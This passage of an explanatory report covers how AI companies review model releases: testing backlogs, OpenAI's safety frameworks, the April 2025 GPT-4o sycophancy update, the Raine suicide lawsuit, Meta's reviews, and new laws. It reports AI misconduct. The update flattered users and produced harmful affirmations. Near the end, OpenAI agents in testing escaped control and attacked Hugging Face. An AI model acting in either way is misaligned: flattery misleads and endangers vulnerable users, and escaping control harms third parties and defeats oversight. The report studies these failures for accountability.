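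A company that releases models often cannot give each one six months without building up a large backlog. The average number of models under review equals the number released per week multiplied by the weeks each review takes. (Queueing theorists call this Little's law.) In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis described Google's fourth release in seven weeks. If Google kept up that pace and reviewed each model for 26 weeks:

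4/7 releases per week × 26 weeks ≈ 15 models under review

This estimate may be a little high. If the seven weeks ran from the first launch to the fourth, they included only three intervals between launches, and the answer is about 11. The pace of launches in one autumn also may not last. At four releases in seven weeks, Google would have just over two models under review on average if each review took 20 business days, and fewer than one if each took a week.

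Long reviews would also make models old by the time they were released. To review GPT-6 Astra for six months before launching it in September 2026, OpenAI would have needed a near-final version in early March, before it had released GPT-5.5. A company can avoid the backlog in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

Halving review time halves the number of models waiting, but testers lose the chance to find the problems that take longest to appear.

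**Parallel reviews** need more people. Fifteen simultaneous reviews might need nearly fifteen teams, and the same few outside groups already appear repeatedly in the table. A company can also split one review among several groups, as OpenAI did when it hired four private firms to try to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra. That shortens the search for faults, but engineers still have to fix each fault before anyone can test the repair.

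**Automated reviews** work best for known dangers, and people still have to interpret the results.

**Incremental reviews** examine only what has changed. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models related to GPT-6 Astra, to the existing system card as an appendix 19 days after the main launch. It tested both models and gave them the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a separate card covering biological, cyber and self-improvement risks. Incremental reviews can miss small changes that add up. If ten updates each raise a dangerous ability by 3%, that ability increases by about 34% overall, though no single update looks important. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing each update with the last model that had a full review.

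Releasing fewer models would allow the longest tests. A company that launched one model every 13 weeks could review each for six months and have only two under review at a time. But its customers would wait longer for improvements, and some would go to a competitor.

A company can also start testing before it finishes training, which is how GPT-4o's red-teamers got ten weeks. This adds testing time without delaying the launch, but testers work on unfinished versions of the model, which the former OpenAI employee objected to.

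### The Preparedness Framework of April 2025

Four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI replaced its 2023 policy with a version built for more frequent launches. It launched o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, the next day. OpenAI said these were the first releases under the new rules, so much of the testing must have taken place before the rules were public. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached the new "High" threshold in any area.

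OpenAI dropped the old "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work, and defined two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes all the engineering for a biological threat without a person |
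| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

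A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and the policy required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified them. This was a smaller change than Goldman and Kahn (2025) suggested in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. They presented it as a loosening because OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk, but that limit applied to a model's score after safeguards. The new policy replaced the score with a judgement about whether the safeguards were good enough, which lets reviewers consider the details more fully but leaves outsiders less to check.

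OpenAI can release a model even after labeling it Critical. It decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, strengthened its safeguards, and then released the model broadly. Astra is OpenAI's most capable broad release so far.

The new policy also allowed quicker reviews. Every covered model goes through the automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". If the model scores below preset thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, and the model can go on sale without a deep dive, which is a slower investigation by human experts. How safe this shortcut is depends on how well OpenAI chose the thresholds.

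Under the new policy, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Persuasion did not qualify, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would deal with it through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. Dropping persuasion also removed slow studies, like the opinion survey for GPT-4o, from the review. One safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-made disinformation, called it a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.

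Steven Adler, the former OpenAI tester, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given some extra training.

The most disputed clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival releases a less protected model, provided, among other conditions, that OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

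That condition should prevent the simplest kind of race. Suppose two companies have the same clause, and the more careful one lowers its safeguards to just above the other's. The less careful company cannot then use the clause to go lower, because its rival's safeguards are still stronger. This works only if both companies measure protection the same way, and each would judge its own safeguards. One careless developer could also lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

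### Missing and late system cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in the same week as the new policy. It said the model was not a frontier model, one that advances the limits of what AI can do. A model no more capable than its predecessors should bring few new catastrophic risks, but OpenAI decides which models count as frontier, and a report would have helped outsiders check that decision. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

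Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published one about three weeks later. It called the first release experimental, as it had called Bard two years earlier, but users could already rely on the model for real work.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August, about six weeks later. OpenAI had taken about twice as long to publish GPT-4o's.

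When a model is released without a card, customers cannot tell whether anyone tested it, or whether a worrying result came up and executives accepted it. A late card can still help researchers, but it cannot help a hospital or school decide whether to adopt the model on the first day. By the time outsiders can point out a weak test, the model may already be in wide use.

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's card on the day of the launch, and later laws have made some safety documents compulsory. On 22 September, 19 days after the launch, OpenAI corrected the card's scores for the model on a set of health questions because it had configured the original test wrongly.

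## Updates to products already in use, 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and within a year released five major updates to the version in ChatGPT. Outside red-teamers and the Safety Advisory Group had examined the original model, but the updates, which mainly changed its personality and helpfulness, went through a lighter process. By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and a growing number were asking it for deeply personal advice. A small change in tone could harm thousands of these people without bringing the model any closer to a capability threshold.

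### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI updates its models. As with the first ChatGPT, engineers train the model on sample answers and then reward it for answers that score well. The score combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, user approval, and adherence to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Engineers often test many small changes separately before combining them in one model.

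For the April update, OpenAI changed how the model used people's feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked useful by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or excessive agreement.

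A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, can give an honest reply that scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, or a flattering one that scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% and user approval for 10%, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes Heron toward flattery even though nobody asked for it.

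OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the finished update.

| Evidence | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could get harmful answers, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the update |
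| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Favourable |
| Expert testers' "vibe checks" | How the model came across to experienced staff who talked to it | Some thought it felt slightly off |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the people who had tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

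The decision put the burden of proof on the testers, who had no measurements to support their impression. Their doubts deserved more weight than they got, because neither of the favourable results measured flattery. The A/B test was especially weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to help judge it, so a flattering model was likely to do well.

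When experienced testers felt uneasy about the update, OpenAI could have waited a few days while someone read conversations from the A/B test and looked for flattery. A short delay would have done little harm, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not planned to announce it in advance. Canceling every update that makes an experienced tester uneasy would be unreasonable, and outsiders don't know how often OpenAI's testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

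OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a more worrying case, found by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and the chatbot wrote affirmations celebrating hunger. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

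OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for flattery that could have blocked the update. Its blocking safety tests focused mainly on misuse, which does not include ordinary requests such as asking for an opinion on a business plan. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance and the way chatbots mirror their users, but launches did not yet depend on their work. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had turned that guidance into a scored test that an update could fail. Such a test was feasible. One simple version involves asking a model the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions and counting how often its answer matches the user's opinion.

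OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison found it thin but was much happier with the second account, published on 2 May, which he likened to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI reviews ordinary updates comes from the second account. It is fairly credible because in it OpenAI describes ignoring its own experts.

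OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned tests for sycophancy, an early trial for volunteers, and fuller release notes. This changed what counted as evidence against an update, but OpenAI did not say who could use that evidence to refuse one, so a tester with doubts still had to persuade whoever made the decision. OpenAI also said it had learned that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", a lesson DSC Communications had learned after its untested software change in 1991.

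### What staff knew and which figures counted

OpenAI mentioned "usage patterns" among the results of its A/B tests but did not say which ones had favoured the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some spoke with the company's permission and others anonymously. Four employees said that people in the trial preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

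Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had worked at Dropbox and Instacart before joining OpenAI in 2022. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley said this was controversial because researchers were used to judging demonstrations by how impressive they were. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

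People may return to a chatbot because it is useful, as OpenAI's spokeswoman argued, or because they have come to depend on it. A team that measures success by return rate counts even the most dependent users as successes. OpenAI already had reason to worry about dependence. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more.

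Employees also described a clearer warning than OpenAI did. The company said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team had said HH felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion was never recorded as a formal test result. The people who made the decision may then have received a vaguer warning than the testers had given one another.

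The problem remained even after OpenAI withdrew the update and went back to GG, a version from late March. Altman's own comments implied that GG was also too flattering, but it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Engineers had combined all the changes in one model, so they could not quickly remove the flattery and keep the rest.

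In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. The company could therefore measure daily visits much better than this kind of harm.

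OpenAI staff had known even earlier that chatbots could hurt vulnerable people. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She was worried about Replika, an outside company that used OpenAI's model to power artificial companions. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to use such products, but OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger said that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", though this does not show that anyone expected HH in particular to hurt people.

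Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some might have become ill anyway, and reporters can only count the cases they hear about. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure does not measure how many the chatbot had made worse.

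A small trial is a poor way to detect rare harm. Suppose 100,000 people try an update while another 100,000 keep the old version, and the update raises the expected number of people showing signs of harm by a tenth, from 70 to 77. Chance alone would often produce a bigger gap, since the standard deviation of the difference is about 12. Yet among 500 million users, the same increase would affect 35,000 more people. A company could run much larger trials, but that would expose more people to the update before the company knew whether it was safe.

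In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusions more. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some customers complained that it was cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company let customers choose friendlier personalities.

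### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it for hours a day. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. Among other changes, they want OpenAI to verify users' ages and end conversations automatically when someone raises methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

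The family amended the suit in October. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the family now accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could increase the damages. A court has yet to test the allegations in the *First Amended Complaint*, though some rest on documents that OpenAI published.

The parents' lawyers argue that Altman moved up GPT-4o's original launch to beat Google, overruled staff who wanted more red-teaming, and left a week for tests that should have taken months. They rely on earlier press reports for the claim about shortened tests. The shortened testing is hard to connect to Adam's death. The tests dealt with catastrophic risks, so longer ones might have revealed nothing about a teenager in distress. OpenAI had also updated the model several times in the 11 months between the launch and his death.

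The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this about the update of 25 April, which came two weeks after Adam died, so the quotation does not show what the model was like when he used it. The March version, GG, could still have affected his last conversations, and Altman acknowledged that more than one update had been too flattering.

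The complaint makes a stronger point about how OpenAI tested for self-harm. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test consisted of a single request and reply. When OpenAI compared it with GPT-5 in August 2025, using conversations with several exchanges, GPT-4o scored 73.5% in the same category. Some of the drop may reflect harder questions. But OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer, so a perfect score on single requests was weak evidence of how safely ChatGPT would respond to someone who talked to it for hours.

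OpenAI had also changed the model's rules. Guidelines from 2022 required it to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec. Under the new rules, ChatGPT should let people in distress feel heard, point them to crisis services and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company moved self-harm from its list of forbidden content to a section on taking extra care.

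The family calls this a deliberate removal of protections to keep people talking. Another plausible reason for the change is that a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected at a dangerous moment. The February rules still said that ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm, and the replies quoted in the complaint appear to break that rule. For a launch review, it matters more whether anyone used long conversations, where the safeguards were weakest, to test the new instruction to keep talking.

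According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated filter flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nobody intervened and the system never ended a conversation. If those figures are right, OpenAI could already detect the danger but had not decided how to respond to it.

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company pointed to Adam's statements that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot. It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT, that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, and that the case fell under a US law that protects online services from some claims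 over content, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

The hundred referrals matter but do not settle the case, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then give dangerous advice in the same conversation. OpenAI's claim about mental health testing could be true even though the company admitted it had no launch test for sycophancy or emotional reliance.

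In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that Adam's family had quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The full conversations would help show how often ChatGPT urged Adam to get help and what it did afterwards.

The Raine suit is now part of a group of cases in California's courts. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In late July a judge was still planning how to proceed. Lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and Swift expected the litigation to last years (*OpenAI, Microsoft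 chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

Four more people's cases followed on 14 October and will probably join the group. Eight state attorneys general filed suits the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and that they cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent, much as states had earlier accused Meta over social media.

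### Meta's reviews and chatbot rules

Meta had run mass-market products for years before it offered the public a chatbot, and a US regulator already required it to review changes to those products. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a $5 billion penalty against the company, then called Facebook, for breaking an earlier privacy order. The order that accompanied the penalty requires Meta to review every new or modified product, service or practice for privacy before introducing it, and to document its decisions. An independent assessor checks the privacy programme every two years.

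This duty covers small updates that might never reach OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but it concerns only privacy. A reviewer applying the duty to a flattering chatbot would ask what personal information the chatbot collected, and could approve the chatbot without judging its advice. Meta's staff also reviewed products for other harms, including risks to children and the spread of false or violent material.

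At the end of May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, people had done nearly all of them, and a product team needed their approval before releasing an update. Under the plan, the team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, along with any requirements to meet before launch. The team itself would confirm that it had met them. Human review would no longer be the default, but people would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk.

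Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts on new and complicated ones, but according to the documents, it was also considering automation in reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Automation could still improve the reviews. If a company has 1,000 proposals a month and programs handle 900, the same number of reviewers can give each remaining proposal up to ten times as much attention, but that benefit disappears if the company cuts the reviewers in proportion.

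The system also depends on sorting the proposals correctly, and it would sort them using answers from the team that wanted to launch. For example, OpenAI's team expected the April update to be a subtle improvement and had good scores to support this, so they could honestly have described it as low-risk.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, which was more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and to produce false information if they acknowledged that it was untrue.

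Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were mistaken, contradicted company policy and should never have been there.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the approvers read those passages and accepted them or missed them in a long document. If they missed the passages, adding another approving department might not have helped, because each department could assume that another had checked the sections on children. The document is not evidence of how often Meta's chatbots talked to children in this way. But staff and contractors used the standards to judge one model after another, so a mistake in them could affect every later update until someone corrected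 it.

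## Legal duties and outside authorities, 2025 to 2026

The Federal Trade Commission's privacy order applied only to Meta. OpenAI accepted outside conditions on its safety decisions in October 2025 because it needed two state officials not to oppose its reorganisation.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, which can have ordinary shareholders but must also serve a stated public purpose. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, to accept the change because they oversee charities. Its first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. After a review of just over a year, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object to a revised plan, on conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings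 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General (2025) put nearly identical conditions into a signed memorandum.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, not shareholders' financial interests. The corporation's senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter.

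The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's board had set up in 2024, stayed with the Foundation. It can demand safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the launch, so it does not have to show that a model is capable of catastrophe. It could have stopped the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which flattered users but crossed no threshold, if someone had told it about the testers' doubts.

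California's memorandum also provided for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, a model could ship if the directors did nothing. An approval right would reverse that default. But OpenAI had not published the contract by September 2026, so outsiders cannot tell which launches need the committee's consent or whether silence counts as consent.

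The two attorneys general do not approve models themselves, but they can insist that OpenAI keep a committee with the power to refuse them. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing that power.

### How the committee has used its power

In November 2025 the committee had four members. Three also sat on the corporation's board. The fourth, the committee's chair Zico Kolter, was not a board member but could attend the board's meetings and see its papers. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a research group in the same field. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is an observer on the corporation's board, not a member. He also advises the US government on AI, and in that role he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

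Christiano's appointment appears to meet Delaware's requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation. California's wording is narrower because it specifies a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until OpenAI had put particular safeguards in place, and that it considered users' mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks. He would not say whether the committee had ever delayed a release (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). At the time, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

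Kolter supplied some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit to "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, quotes the transcript and counts it as evidence that OpenAI was complying with this condition.

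The committee chair's testimony is the best public evidence that anyone on OpenAI's board has slowed a launch. He was describing his own committee, but he spoke under oath, and the other people involved could contradict him. He did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. Because the executives agreed each time, his testimony doesn't show what would happen if they refused.

Not For Private Gain's more serious complaint is that it found no sign of anyone working full time for the committee, whose members are part-time directors. It is also unclear whether OpenAI told the committee about earlier escapes by its AI agents before some of them attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in 2022, when they learned of ChatGPT after its launch. A committee with two or three analysts who could read test results for themselves would be much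 harder to keep uninformed.

### Publishing, keeping promises and getting permission

Legislators can require a company to publish its test results, to follow its own safety policy, or to get an official's permission before a release. Only the last is a licence. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, does alarmingly well on a test of biological weapons knowledge. If its developer only has to publish, it can report the score and launch anyway. If it also has to follow its own policy, it must add the safeguards the policy requires for that score, but it chose those safeguards and the score that triggers them when it wrote the policy. Under a licence, an official could refuse the launch even if the developer had fully followed its policy.

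California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety commitments and keep them. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers, who can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
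| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties falling on developers that earn over $500 million a year | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Close to California's rule |
| What is due by release? | A public report on the model, with a summary of the risk assessment | A report to the European Commission, or an interim one with the rest up to 15 business days later | A public report similar to California's |
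| How soon must developers report serious incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force? | Since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Due in January 2027 |

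California law requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reviews safeguards before deciding to release a model, and uses outside evaluators. The developer sets the thresholds and chooses which tests to run and how long they last. It may wait until launch day to publish its report, which is soon enough for customers but gives critics no chance to respond before the release. The law also bars false statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report it, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

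The European code is more demanding. Developers who sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also agree to have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched properly and found nobody qualified. But developers still write the criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission reads their report without having to approve it. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards or have the model withdrawn from the European market.

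New York came closest to banning dangerous releases. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to replace much of it, including the ban, with rules like California's. Even the original bill did not require developers to get a licence. They would have judged the risk themselves before release, and a court might have disagreed later.

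A company's legal duty to follow its own policy is harder to enforce when the policy is vague, because the company has more room to defend itself. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's policy therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the policy was ambiguously worded and that those safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

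### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for California and Europe, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond what the law required.

The new framework sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers, and the upper two closely match "High" and "Critical" in the older policy. In cybersecurity, a tier 1 model gives help that attackers could mostly find elsewhere. Weapons and loss of control have similar tiers, though OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has not set tiers for harmful manipulation.

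Reaching a tier does not by itself stop a launch. As under the older policy, staff judge how much risk remains after safeguards, and OpenAI must add more safeguards if that risk is too high. The assessment goes into one document that serves as the "Model Report" in Europe and the "Transparency Report" in California.

OpenAI OpCo LLC carries the legal responsibility in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited carries it in Europe. OpenAI's lawyers manage changes to the framework and present important ones to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish company's directors "for oversight", which sounds weaker than approval. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. It must also reassess the framework at least once a year.

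Not For Private Gain calls this a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The older policy covers models that OpenAI uses internally and requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards. The new one doesn't require a halt and covers internal use only in some cases. The campaign also objects that OpenAI now says only that it "may" consult outside experts, but this is a smaller change than it sounds, because the older policy commits OpenAI to outside testing only when it is available and feasible.

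The difference matters because California can fine OpenAI for breaking the framework it publishes under the act, but would probably need another legal basis if OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. A sensible lawyer would advise a company to put fewer promises in the enforceable document, since a company that promises little is safer from prosecution than one that promises a lot and sometimes falls short. This is a weakness in the law more than proof of bad faith at OpenAI.

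### Government testing before release

President Donald Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to give the federal government early access to their most capable models. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Officials had considered a 90-day review, but the final order allows up to 30 days.

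The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the executive order covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Crowell & Moring counts the 30-day window for government access back from public release, but Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* counts it back from the model's release to "other trusted partners". On the second reading, the government sees a model before the developer's first selected customers do, when the model is easier to fix.

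The order rules out any mandatory licence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the government had looked at GPT-6 Astra before its September release and had not asked for any changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) pointed out that this was less reassuring than it sounded, because OpenAI did not need the government's approval. Government testers might still have found something that OpenAI would have wanted to fix, so it is somewhat reassuring that they requested no changes, but nobody outside knows how thoroughly they looked.

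A law firm suggests in an analysis on Mondaq that refusing to take part could attract scrutiny and damage a company's reputation, so the scheme is close to mandatory in practice. That may be true for a company that sells to the government. But voluntary access can end abruptly, as it reportedly did for the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

### Investigations and lawsuits

American authorities have more power after something goes wrong. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry begun that summer. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission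 is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need a law about AI. It cannot approve or refuse a model in advance, but an investigation can lead to compulsory reviews of every later product, as happened in its 2019 settlement with Meta.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about a year after he agreed not to oppose its restructuring. The case concerns the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face during a test. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The defendants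 are the corporation and the Foundation, whose committee is supposed to oversee the corporation's safety.

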